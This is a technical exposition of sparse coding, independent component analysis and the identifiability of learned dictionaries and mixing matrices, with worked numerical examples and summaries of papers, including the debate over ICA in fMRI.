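In the probabilistic version of sparse coding, each coefficient has a prior proportional to exp(−βS(s)), where S is the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary is complete, with as many atoms as dimensions, and the noise shrinks to zero, each observation has only one possible code, s = Wx, where W is the inverse of the dictionary. The log-likelihood of one observation is then

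log|det W| − β Σᵢ S(uᵢ), with u = Wx,

plus a constant. This is the infomax objective, provided that the slope of g equals the sparse prior. For the standard S-shaped function, the implied penalty is 2 log cosh(u/2), which grows like |u| once u is large. Infomax with its default setting is therefore close to sparse coding with an L1 penalty.

The first term prevents W from shrinking to make the penalty small. Olshausen and Field obtained a similar effect by adjusting the lengths of their atoms. If the data are white and W is restricted to rotations, the first term is zero and only the penalty is left. Choosing the rotation whose outputs have the smallest L1 norm is then maximum-likelihood ICA for Laplace sources.

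Sparse coding and ICA differ again when any of these conditions fails. With an overcomplete dictionary or noise, sparse coding has to search for each code, whereas ICA computes every coefficient with a fixed linear filter and almost never produces an exact zero. If the prior is flat instead of heavy-tailed, the method is still ICA but no longer favours sparse codes.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997) applied infomax to natural images in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. In the earlier conference version (Bell and Sejnowski, 1996), they reported that many of the filters were localized and oriented, and that some resembled those of Olshausen and Field. They compared these filters with those from PCA and another form of whitening, both of which also remove correlations. The ICA outputs were more heavy-tailed than the outputs of either method, and this difference again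 comes from the choice of axes.

The resemblance to Olshausen and Field's atoms is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The two groups started from different principles, but their objectives are nearly the same when the dictionary is complete. The standard infomax function also favours heavy-tailed outputs, whether or not they are independent. Eichhorn and colleagues later found that ICA outputs on natural images remain far from independent. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports that the neuroscientist Ringach observed important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of simple cells in the macaque visual cortex.

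### One data set, two answers

Sparsity and independence can also select different axes for the same data. In the example with four equally likely points at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), minimising the L1 norm recovers two sources, exactly one of which is active at a time. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the points' coordinates become (±0.71, ±0.71). All four sign combinations are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent. They satisfy every condition of Comon's theorem, and ICA therefore returns the rotated axes. FastICA does too, because the excess kurtosis is further from zero on the rotated axes (−2) than on the original ones (−1).

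Apart from scale, this data set is the same as the one in the example of the two coin flips, where the L1 penalty chose the wrong axes. Whether the L1 penalty or ICA gives the wrong axes depends on how the data arose, and collecting more points cannot show which. Minimising the L1 norm is appropriate if one assumes that the causes exclude one another, and ICA is appropriate if one assumes that they are independent.

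Identification usually requires less than full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that pairwise mean independence is also enough to identify sufficiently general sources. Under this condition, knowing one source does not change the average value of another. The four points are an exception because both pairs of axes meet the condition.

### The dispute over brain imaging

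Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Analysts often model each scan as a weighted sum of maps, each showing how strongly one pattern of activity involves each voxel. In spatial ICA, the maps are the sources and the voxels are the samples. There is no physical reason for the maps to be independent, but ICA often gives useful results.

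In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most common algorithms, infomax and FastICA, succeed because the maps are sparse. They first reanalysed scans of people looking at eight categories of images, such as faces, houses and shoes. The brain responses to different categories overlapped heavily, so they were surely not independent. When the researchers ran ICA separately on the scans for each category, the resulting maps still identified the category in held-out scans with 89% accuracy for infomax and 82% for FastICA.

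#### Boxes and checkerboards

To separate the roles of sparsity and independence, Daubechies and colleagues simulated pairs of maps on a grid of 100 by 100 voxels. In each map, values were centred on 2 inside a rectangular active region and on −1 in the background. They could change the overlap between the two regions by sliding one rectangle. The maps are independent when the second rectangle covers the same fraction of the first as it does of the whole grid. For example, rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the grid are independent if they overlap in 3% of it.

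With these medium boxes and one choice of distribution for the active values, infomax and FastICA both failed when the maps were independent but succeeded when the boxes did not overlap, which makes the maps dependent. A slower algorithm that also learned the distributions did better on the independent maps. With small boxes, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, infomax and FastICA succeeded at every overlap tested. Across box sizes, sparsity affected success much more than independence did, although FastICA performed best on independent maps when the boxes were medium or large.

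The researchers then scanned three people who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disk. The wedges are independent within the disk when they overlap by 40 degrees, because each then covers the same fraction of the other wedge as of the whole disk (40/120 = 120/360). Other sessions used no overlap or a larger one. Scans with each wedge shown alone provided reference maps. ICA was not noticeably more successful with the independent wedges. In most cases it was more successful when the researchers analyzed the whole brain instead of only the region that responds to the disk, which makes the active region a smaller fraction of the voxels.

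#### The reply

*Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013) traced the failures to the shapes of the simulated distributions. A map contains both active and background voxels, so its distribution is a mixture of the two. For the medium and large boxes, this mixture has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, which suits neither the kurtosis version of FastICA nor infomax with its default assumption of heavy-tailed sources.

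They repeated the simulation with sources that had the same distributions but were independent by construction, and used a new random mixing matrix for each of 100 data sets. They also added a very large active region, chosen to maximise the kurtosis. Their error index is 0 for perfect separation. With two sources, it is 1 when every output contains both equally. They counted values below 0.1 as good.

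| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, heavy-tailed | Infomax, flat | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM, a flexible algorithm that handles both heavy-tailed and flat sources, succeeded in every case. Each version of infomax succeeded when its assumption suited the sources. When the assumption was badly wrong, the error was close to 1, as in the uniform-source example, where seeking positive kurtosis led to the 45-degree mixture.

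Calhoun and colleagues also examined an example in which infomax and FastICA separated two sources. Daubechies and colleagues had described the sources as Gaussian and attributed the separation to their sparsity. However, each source switches between a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and such a mixture is not Gaussian. The two sources had an excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5, so standard ICA algorithms should be able to separate them.

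#### Weighing the two studies

The flexible algorithm's results show that ICA can recover independent sources that are not sparse. The large-box results are the clearest evidence, because those sources have no heavy tails. The very large box is weaker evidence. Calhoun and colleagues describe it as barely sparse because most of its voxels are active, but they also show that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. ICA first subtracts the mean, which leaves most voxels in that map close to zero and a few far from it.

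A simplified map that equals 1 in a fraction p of the voxels and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is −1.5 when a third of the voxels are active and about 15 when 5% are. It is also about 15 when 95% are active, because exchanging active and inactive voxels does not change p(1 − p). Extending the checkerboard analysis to the whole brain therefore makes the maps sparser and, in this simplified case, changes the sign of their excess kurtosis. The experiment does not show which of these changes helped the algorithms.

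The reply leaves part of the original study intact. Its new box simulations used only independent sources, so they did not test how the algorithms handle dependent ones. Daubechies and colleagues had shown that infomax and FastICA can separate dependent maps, and Calhoun and colleagues accept this result and describe it as already well known. A successful analysis with these algorithms is therefore weak evidence that the underlying brain maps are independent.

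Daubechies and colleagues recommended methods that seek sparse maps directly, for instance with an L1 penalty, and noted that the maps might be sparse only after a change of basis, such as to wavelets. Calhoun and colleagues instead recommended more flexible ICA algorithms. A sparsity prior is risky in temporal ICA, where the sources are time courses instead of maps, because the distribution of a time course's values is more often flat than heavy-tailed. According to Calhoun and colleagues, early results with temporal ICA were unconvincing, for reasons that were unclear until extended infomax appeared.

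## When a sparse code and its dictionary are unique

Comon's theorem requires independent sources and an invertible mixing matrix. Sparsity can replace both assumptions, but only under other conditions. These conditions are much milder if we know the dictionary and only have to find the code for each observation.

The dictionary A has n rows, one per measurement, and m columns, one per atom. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

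### A known dictionary

Suppose that two k-sparse codes s and s′ give the same observation, so that A(s − s′) = 0. The difference s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if the codes differ, some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The code is therefore unique if every 2k atoms are linearly independent. The converse also holds. If a weighted sum of 2k atoms is zero and the weights are not all zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same observation.

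*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states the uniqueness condition in terms of the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Any code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest possible code for its observation. We can therefore confirm that a code is the sparsest by checking that it has fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries, without searching the exponentially many possible supports.

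In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, any two directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with one active feature is unique. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the units' values are (0.5, 0.87), which equals −1 times the third direction. If codes can be negative, the sparsest code therefore uses only the third feature, which is not active.

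Large random dictionaries do much better. If the entries of A are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, any n atoms are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is n + 1. With n = 100 measurements, every code with up to 50 active atoms is unique, whether the dictionary has 200 atoms or 200,000.

### Coherence, restricted isometry and the number of measurements

Computing the spark requires a search through subsets of atoms. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is much easier to compute. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries. This test is cautious because μ depends only on pairs of atoms. For 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions, μ cannot be below about 0.095, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness for codes with more than 5 nonzero entries.

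The same bound also guarantees that two practical algorithms find the code, even though finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, selects the atom that best matches the observation, refits the coefficients of all the atoms selected so far, subtracts the result from the observation and repeats with the remainder. Let the atoms have length one and let c be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The observation's dot product with the corresponding atom is at least c(1 − μ(k − 1)) in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most μc. Its dot product with an inactive atom is at most cμk in absolute value. The first bound is larger than the second whenever k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the algorithm selects an active atom, and the same argument applies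 at every later step.

Basis pursuit, the other algorithm, finds the code with the smallest L1 norm that rebuilds the observation exactly. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Linear independence alone does not protect a code against noise. If some atoms are nearly dependent, a tiny measurement error can change the code completely. Candes and Tao (2005), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition that excludes such cases. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

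(1 − δₖ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖s‖²

holds for every k-sparse s, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, k-sparse codes are unique. If it is 0.5, two k-sparse codes at distance 1 from each other give observations at least 0.71 apart, so a small error in the observation cannot hide a large error in the code. For basis pursuit to find the code, Candes and Tao need a stricter condition, which holds for instance if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below 1/4.

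Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, uses random matrices to meet such conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the standard count:

n ≥ C k log(m/k),

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, m or k. With 10,000 atoms and 10 active, k log(m/k) is about 69. A random Gaussian dictionary with only 20 rows would already make these codes unique, but the larger number also makes recovery stable and lets efficient algorithms succeed.

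In practice, codes can often be recovered with far more nonzero entries than these guarantees allow. With half as many measurements as atoms, Candes and Tao's theorem for Gaussian matrices covers codes with at most about 0.023% nonzero entries. In their experiments, L1 minimisation recovered codes with up to about 17%.

### An unknown dictionary

When we also have to learn the dictionary, we can recover it only up to the order and scale of its atoms. In the simplest case, k = 1, every observation is a multiple of a single atom, and Hillar and Sommer show that m observations, one per atom, are enough to determine the dictionary. Any other dictionary that gives these observations 1-sparse codes must contain an atom along each observed direction. The true atoms all point in different directions, so the atoms of the two dictionaries match one to one.

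With k = 2 or more, an observation shows only a mixture of atoms. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness under the following conditions:

- Every 2k atoms are linearly independent.
- Every code has exactly k nonzero entries, and each of the possible supports occurs in at least k + 1 observations.
- Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports span k + 1 dimensions.

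There are C(m, k) possible supports, the number of ways to choose k atoms from m, so the theorem requires (k + 1)C(m, k) observations. It guarantees that any other dictionary and codes that meet the same conditions are equivalent to the true ones. Restricting the alternatives in this way is a weakness. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that the last condition comes close to assuming uniqueness.

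Hillar and Sommer removed the restriction on the alternative dictionary, which can be any set of m atoms that rebuilds every observation exactly with k-sparse codes. They still assume that every 2k true atoms are linearly independent. They prove that a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² codes makes the dictionary unique, and that the same codes work for every dictionary that meets this assumption. If the coefficients are random and the dictionary is fixed beforehand, k + 1 observations per support are enough with probability one. Under these conditions, any algorithm that rebuilds the data exactly with k-sparse codes must find the true dictionary.

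Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers randomly compressed 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs to half their dimension and learned a dictionary from the compressed data alone. The dictionary's atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches produced oriented, localized patterns like those that sparse coding finds in uncompressed patches. Dictionary learning had therefore recovered the codes without any information about the compression, as the theorem predicts for data that fit the model. Since photographs fit the model only loosely, the result is better evidence that the codes are stable than that they represent the true factors behind the images.

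### Why varied combinations isolate single atoms

Suppose each observation combines two of many atoms. Observations that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin. Enough of them determine the plane but not the atoms, because many pairs of directions span the same plane. Observations that combine atoms 1 and 3 determine a second plane. If the three atoms are linearly independent, the two planes meet only along the line of atom 1, which determines that atom up to sign and length. If atom 1 appeared only with atom 2, no second plane would contain it, and its direction would remain undetermined.

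In general, each support corresponds to a k-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces containing an atom intersect in the line it spans. The proof first shows that any alternative dictionary contains the same subspaces. If many more observations share one true support than there are possible alternative supports, at least k of these observations must also share an alternative support. Those k observations span both the true subspace and the alternative one, so the two are the same.

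Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data do not need to contain every combination of atoms. Their result requires only that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common, and that each atom belongs to the same number of supports. For example, we could arrange 64 atoms in an 8-by-8 grid and let each row and each column be a support. Each atom then belongs to two supports, its row and its column, which have no other atom in common, so 16 supports can replace the 4.4 billion possible sets of eight atoms.

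The dictionary also does not need to fully satisfy the spark condition. In one example, four of six atoms in five dimensions are linearly dependent, but the data only combine atoms in pairs that are neighbours in a cycle. No two of these pairs together make up the dependent set, so the dictionary can still be recovered.

### Noise and a dictionary of the wrong size

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for reconstruction errors. If every observation lies within a distance ε of its reconstruction, and ε is small enough, each recovered atom differs from a true one by at most a constant times ε, after reordering and rescaling. The errors in the codes are also bounded and shrink to zero with ε. These bounds hold for the worst possible noise of a given size, so random noise may cause smaller errors.

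The theorem also covers a learner that uses too many atoms. In the grid example, each extra atom lowers the guaranteed number of true atoms by one, so a learned dictionary with 70 atoms would contain at least 58 of the 64 true ones, up to noise. The guarantee weakens faster when each atom belongs to more supports. A learner with fewer than 64 atoms could not rebuild the data within the allowed error.

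Another version of the theorem replaces the fixed limit of k active atoms with the requirement that the codes have as few nonzero entries as possible over the whole data set. The dictionary is still unique up to noise, but this version requires more observations per support.

Although the grid has only 16 supports, the proof still needs many observations, more than (k − 1)C(m, k) on each support, because it must allow for every support that an alternative code might use. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of that number was usually enough. They leave open how many observations are necessary.

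### Complete dictionaries need far fewer samples

Once we know a complete dictionary, which has as many atoms as dimensions, we can invert it to compute each code without assuming sparsity. We need sparsity only to identify the dictionary, and this takes much less data.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assumed that each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability θ, and that the nonzero values are random and symmetric around zero. They proved that if θ is at least 1/n and below a fixed constant, a constant times n log n observations are enough to make the true dictionary unique with high probability, up to order and scale, among dictionaries that use no atom more often than the true dictionary uses its most frequent one.

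The proof considers each atom's activity across all observations. Because the dictionary is invertible, each atom's record of activity is a weighted sum of the recorded measurements. If every atom is active in 10% of the observations, a mixture of two records is nonzero in about 19% of them, since the records rarely overlap. The true records are therefore the sparsest ones that any weighted sum can produce. The sample count is also close to the minimum when each observation contains about one atom, because every atom must appear at least once to be learned.

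Cohen and Gillis make no probabilistic assumptions. In a complete dictionary of m atoms, an observation whose coefficient for atom i is zero lies on the hyperplane spanned by the other m − 1 atoms. There are m such hyperplanes, one for each atom, and finding them is enough to recover the dictionary because each atom lies in the intersection of all but one of them.

Suppose that N observations lie on one true hyperplane, that any m − 1 of them are linearly independent, and that an alternative dictionary does not include this hyperplane. Each of the alternative's m hyperplanes contains at most m − 2 of these observations, since m − 1 of them would span the true hyperplane. Each observation has at least m − k zeros in its alternative code, so it lies on at least m − k of the alternative's hyperplanes. Therefore N(m − k) ≤ m(m − 2). If every true hyperplane contains more than m(m − 2)/(m − k)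 observations, the dictionary is unique.

The total number of observations grows as m³/(m − k)². If a fixed fraction of each code is zero, even 10%, a number of observations proportional to m can be enough. A single zero per code can also identify the dictionary, but that takes on the order of m³ observations.

Uniqueness depends on where the observations lie as well as how many there are. With three atoms and two active at a time, each observation lies on one of the three planes spanned by pairs of atoms. Nine observations split 3, 3 and 3 among these planes can have two different sparse decompositions, a case Cohen and Gillis use to refute a theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. Nine observations split 4, 3 and 2 have a unique decomposition if no observation in a group lies on a plane already identified and any two observations in the group are linearly independent. Random data would almost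 never produce the ambiguous arrangement, so theorems about random codes can rule it out.

For 64 atoms with 8 active at a time, the theorems require very different amounts of data:

| Result | Type of dictionary | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Any with independent sets of 2k atoms | 40 billion |
| Hillar and Sommer, codes that suit every such dictionary | Any with independent sets of 2k atoms | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
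| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | Any with independent sets of 2k atoms | 40 billion |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, grid supports | Overcomplete or complete, with noise | 500 billion |
| Spielman and colleagues, random codes | Complete | A constant times 266 |
| Cohen and Gillis, well-placed codes | Complete | At least 82 |

Most data sets are too small to reach any of these numbers except the last two. The numbers are sufficient, but a learner may succeed with far less data.

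### What efficient algorithms find

A uniqueness theorem describes the best solution but gives no practical way to find it. To search for the sparse records of activity, Spielman and colleagues replaced the L0 norm with the L1 norm. Their algorithm, ER-SpUD, looks for the weighted sum of measurements with the smallest L1 norm. It excludes the zero solution with a constraint built from one observation or the sum of two. Each choice of constraint gives a linear program. The algorithm solves many of these programs and keeps the sparsest independent results.

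Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that the ER-SpUD algorithm works with high probability if each observation has at most about √n active atoms and there are about n² log² n observations. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) showed that a slight variant needs only about n log n observations. It also showed that the original algorithm needs about n^1.99 observations even for a small chance of success, which contradicts an earlier published result.

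More data cannot remove the limit on sparsity. When the number of active atoms exceeds a constant times √(n log n), a dense mixture of many records usually has a smaller L1 norm than any single true record that meets the constraint. With n = 10,000 atoms, √(n log n) is about 300, whereas the uniqueness theorem allows a fixed fraction of the atoms to be active. Between these limits, the L0 norm still identifies the dictionary, but this L1 method does not find it.

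Most dictionary learning algorithms, like the 1996 algorithm for natural images, alternate between updating the codes and updating the atoms, and they can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the result. Spielman and colleagues tested two such algorithms, K-SVD and online dictionary learning, on random dictionaries with 10 to 60 atoms and 1 to 10 active atoms per observation. Both sometimes stopped at local optima on relatively sparse problems, even when the researchers kept the best of five random starts. A variant of ER-SpUD solved almost every case except those with 10 atoms and at least 6 active. Two training runs can therefore produce different dictionaries even when the data determine a single best one.

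Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective that K-SVD tries to minimise. Without this property, the algorithm could move away from the true dictionary, but the property does not guarantee that the algorithm will reach it from a random start.

### When two features usually occur together

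Even a perfect optimiser can return the wrong dictionary. Suppose the true atoms d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length one, and let d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/1.41 be a merged atom, also of length one. Every active feature has strength 1. We compare the true dictionary {d₁, d₂} with the merged dictionary {d₁, d₃}, allowing negative coefficients and requiring exact reconstruction. The merged dictionary represents d₂ as 1.41d₃ − d₁, and d₁ + d₂ as 1.41d₃.

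| Observation | L1 cost with {d₁, d₂} | L1 cost with {d₁, d₃} |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| d₂ alone | 1 | 2.41 |
| d₁ and d₂ together | 2 | 1.41 |

The merged dictionary's penalty is 1.41 higher when d₂ occurs alone and 0.59 lower when both features occur together, so its average penalty is lower if the features occur together more than about 2.41 times as often as d₂ occurs alone. For example, if 30% of the observations contain only d₁, 10% only d₂ and 60% both, the average penalty is 1.60 for the true dictionary and 1.39 for the merged one. These averages would be the same in a larger sample with the same proportions.

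The merged dictionary would also be misleading to interpret. When only the second feature is present, the coefficient of d₁ is −1, although the first feature is absent. If the codes had to be non-negative, {d₁, d₃} could not reconstruct d₂ alone. But a learner with three atoms could keep both true atoms and add d₃, which would lower the L1 penalty whenever the two features occur together. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem called feature absorption.

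Counting nonzero entries (the L0 norm) does not help here, because the merged dictionary gives a lower total whenever the pair is more common than d₂ alone. It uses one more entry than the true dictionary for d₂ alone and one fewer for the pair. The uniqueness theorems do not cover this example, because the true codes sometimes use every atom in the dictionary and all observations of the pair are identical, whereas the theorems require observations with the same support to point in different directions.

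The two norms can favour different dictionaries when the features vary in strength. Suppose that each active feature has an independent strength, uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The two strengths are then almost never equal, so the merged dictionary also needs two atoms for the pair, and the L0 norm favours the true dictionary over the merged one at any frequency. The L1 norm still favours the merged dictionary if the pair occurs more than about 3.9 times as often as d₂ alone.

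### Codes that are only approximately sparse

Bruckstein and colleagues point out that real data rarely have codes with many exact zeros; more often, a few coefficients are large and the rest are small. They recommend measures of how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the code gains nonzero entries.

The small coefficients can add up. Suppose 64 perpendicular atoms of length one have coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/64. Keeping the eight largest coefficients preserves about 94% of the vector's squared length, but the discarded part is 25% as long as the vector. To apply a theorem about 8-sparse codes, we would have to treat the discarded part as noise.

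Noise of this kind is harmless only below a threshold. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which two perpendicular atoms of length one never occur together. A single atom halfway between them, (d₁ + d₂)/2, reconstructs either one with an error of 0.71. If the learner tolerates errors that large, it can merge the two features into one.

The threshold depends on the true dictionary and codes, and no one knows an efficient way to compute it in general. Even checking whether every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent is NP-hard. For sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate isometry condition that applies only to the combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

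## Sparse connections between sources and observations

Theorems about sparse codes require some sources to be inactive in each observation. If each source reaches only a few of the measurements, the sources can be identified when all of them are active all the time. They can even be Gaussian, as in the earlier example with one microphone per source, because rotating the sources usually fills in zeros of the mixing matrix A.

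### Reading the columns off the covariance

Abrahamsen and Rigollet studied random matrices that mix s sources into r measurements. Each entry is nonzero with probability θ, and the nonzero entries are Gaussian. The sources only have to be uncorrelated, there may be more sources than measurements, and each measurement may contain independent noise.

Their algorithm recovers one column of A at a time. Suppose a source of variance one reaches measurements 1 to 6 with weights 2, 4, 1, 3, −1 and 5. If no other source affects these covariances, measurement 1 has covariances of 2, 6 and −2 with measurements 3, 4 and 5, and measurement 2 has covariances of 4, 12 and −4 with them. The ratio is always 2 because, for these measurements, both rows of the covariance matrix are multiples of the same column of A. If a second source reaches only measurements 1 and 6, it changes their covariance, so the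 ratio at measurement 6 is no longer 2. The algorithm therefore looks for the most frequent ratio and keeps the measurements where it occurs.

The algorithm then compares every other row with row 1 at those measurements. For measurement 6, the covariances are 5, 15 and −5, which are 2.5 times those of measurement 1, so its weight is 2.5 times as large. The algorithm takes the median of the ratios to guard against interference from other sources. After fixing the scale, it subtracts the source's contribution from the covariance matrix and starts again.

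This works when the supports of different columns rarely overlap. The theorem holds for θ between a multiple of log(r)/r and a multiple of 1/√s. With 10,000 sources and as many measurements, and ignoring the unspecified constants, each source could connect to between about 9 and 90 measurements. Near the upper limit of θ, the number of samples must grow roughly as s². If θ is s^(−3/4), the number of samples must grow only slightly faster than √s.

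Recovering sources through sparse connections is formally the same problem as dictionary learning, with the roles exchanged. Each measurement's values across all samples are a sparse combination of the sources' values across those samples, so the sources act as the atoms and the measurements as the observations.

### Which patterns of connections work

Ng and colleagues replace the random matrix with three explicit conditions on a square, invertible A:

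- Structural variability: the supports of any two columns differ in more than one position.
- Triangular form: reordering the rows and columns can turn A into a matrix with only zeros above the diagonal.
- Faithfulness: the covariance matrix satisfies no equations except those that the pattern of zeros implies.

Under these conditions, of all the matrices that give the right covariance and can take triangular form, the one with the fewest nonzero entries is the true mixing matrix, up to the order and signs of its columns.

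The smallest example where identification fails has two sources and two measurements. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let A′ have rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). Both matrices give the measurements variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, and both have three nonzero entries. In A, the first source reaches both measurements and the second reaches only measurement 2. In A′, the first source reaches only measurement 1 and the second reaches both. The two columns of A differ in one position, so A violates structural variability. The L1 penalty is lower for A′ (2.83) than for A (3), so minimizing it would select A′ even if A had produced the data.

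With three sources, the matrix might have rows (1.3, 0, 0), (0.7, 1.1, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.9). Any two of its columns have two positions where only one of them is zero. Rotating the first two columns to remove the weight 0.7 changes the first to (1.10, 0, 0.34) and the second to (0.70, 1.30, 0.21). This creates one zero but removes two, so the number of connections rises from five to six. In general, a rotation that removes a connection shared by two columns fills in the positions where only one of them was zero. Ng and colleagues prove that structural variability is necessary, since without it some other matrix with the same covariance has at least as many zeros.

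The weights in this example are deliberately irregular. Their pattern of zeros implies one equation, Σ₁₁Σ₂₃ = Σ₁₂Σ₁₃, where Σ is the covariance matrix. If every nonzero weight were 1, Σ would also satisfy Σ₁₂ = Σ₁₃, which the pattern does not imply, so faithfulness would fail. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy faithfulness with probability one.

Another small example shows why a condition like triangular form matters. The matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) connects three sources and three measurements in a cycle, and its columns satisfy structural variability. The columns of the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) point in different directions. However, both matrices have zeros in the same places and give the same covariance matrix, with variances of 5 and covariances of 2, so counting connections cannot distinguish them.

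The first two conditions have a counterpart in causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables cause which. If two Gaussian variables are correlated, we cannot tell from their correlation which one is the cause. Under Ng and colleagues' equivalence, this ambiguity corresponds to the failing example with two sources. The irregular three-source matrix corresponds to two independent causes with a common effect, and in that case correlations are enough to identify which variables are the causes. A matrix meets the two conditions exactly when the corresponding causal graph, which must have no cycles, is the only one that implies its set of conditional independences.

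Minimising the number of connections exactly is computationally difficult, so Ng and colleagues use a penalty that grows with a weight's size but levels off for large weights. They run the search several times because it can stop at a local optimum. In simulations with 10 sources and 1,000 samples, they varied the share of Gaussian sources from none to all. FastICA became less accurate as the share rose, while their method's accuracy was fairly stable, as expected, because it uses only the covariance.

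### Why independence fails under nonlinear mixing

Many measurements depend nonlinearly on their causes. Nonlinear ICA models the measurements as x = f(s), where s is the vector of sources and f is an unknown invertible function. Comon's theorem does not apply to this model, and assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian is not enough to identify them.

A transformation can turn two independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1, into two new variables that are also independent and uniform but each depend on both sources. One such transformation converts each source to a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and applies the inverse conversion to each result. It turns the pair (0.5, 0.9), for example, into (0.18, 0.82), and changing only the second source to 0.5 moves both new values to 0.5. A different function f can produce exactly the same observations from the new variables.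 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that there are infinitely many such alternatives.

Researchers in deep learning met the same problem when they tried to learn disentangled representations, whose components match the true factors one to one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. A method given only the observations cannot distinguish the new factors from the old, so it needs assumptions about the data as well as a preference for certain solutions.

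The theorem leaves open whether the built-in biases of common methods suit realistic data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a distribution over codes instead of a single code. They compared six training objectives designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

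Choosing a good model without labels was also difficult. When the researchers reused settings that had scored well for one seed, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure, but in only 59.3% on a different data set. If ties were rare, 50% would indicate no benefit. Measures available without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the better models either. All the data sets were synthetic or tightly controlled, so the complexity of natural images did not cause these failures.

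One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a time index, that changes the distributions of the sources. The sources must be independent given its value. According to *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023), most such results require that every source depend on the auxiliary variable and that 2n + 1 distinct values of the variable be available for n sources. The other remedy is to restrict the mixing function f, for example by assuming that its connections are sparse.

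### Structural sparsity

For a nonlinear function, the matrix of connections is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which observation i changes with source j. These rates depend on the values of the sources, so a connection counts as present if its rate is nonzero for at least one setting of those values.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) uses a condition called structural sparsity, which requires that for every source, there is a set of observations that share only that source. For example, if observation 1 depends on sources 1 and 2, and observation 4 on sources 1 and 3, source 1 is the only source they share. Garfinkle and Hillar used the same condition to isolate dictionary atoms, with samples in place of observed variables.

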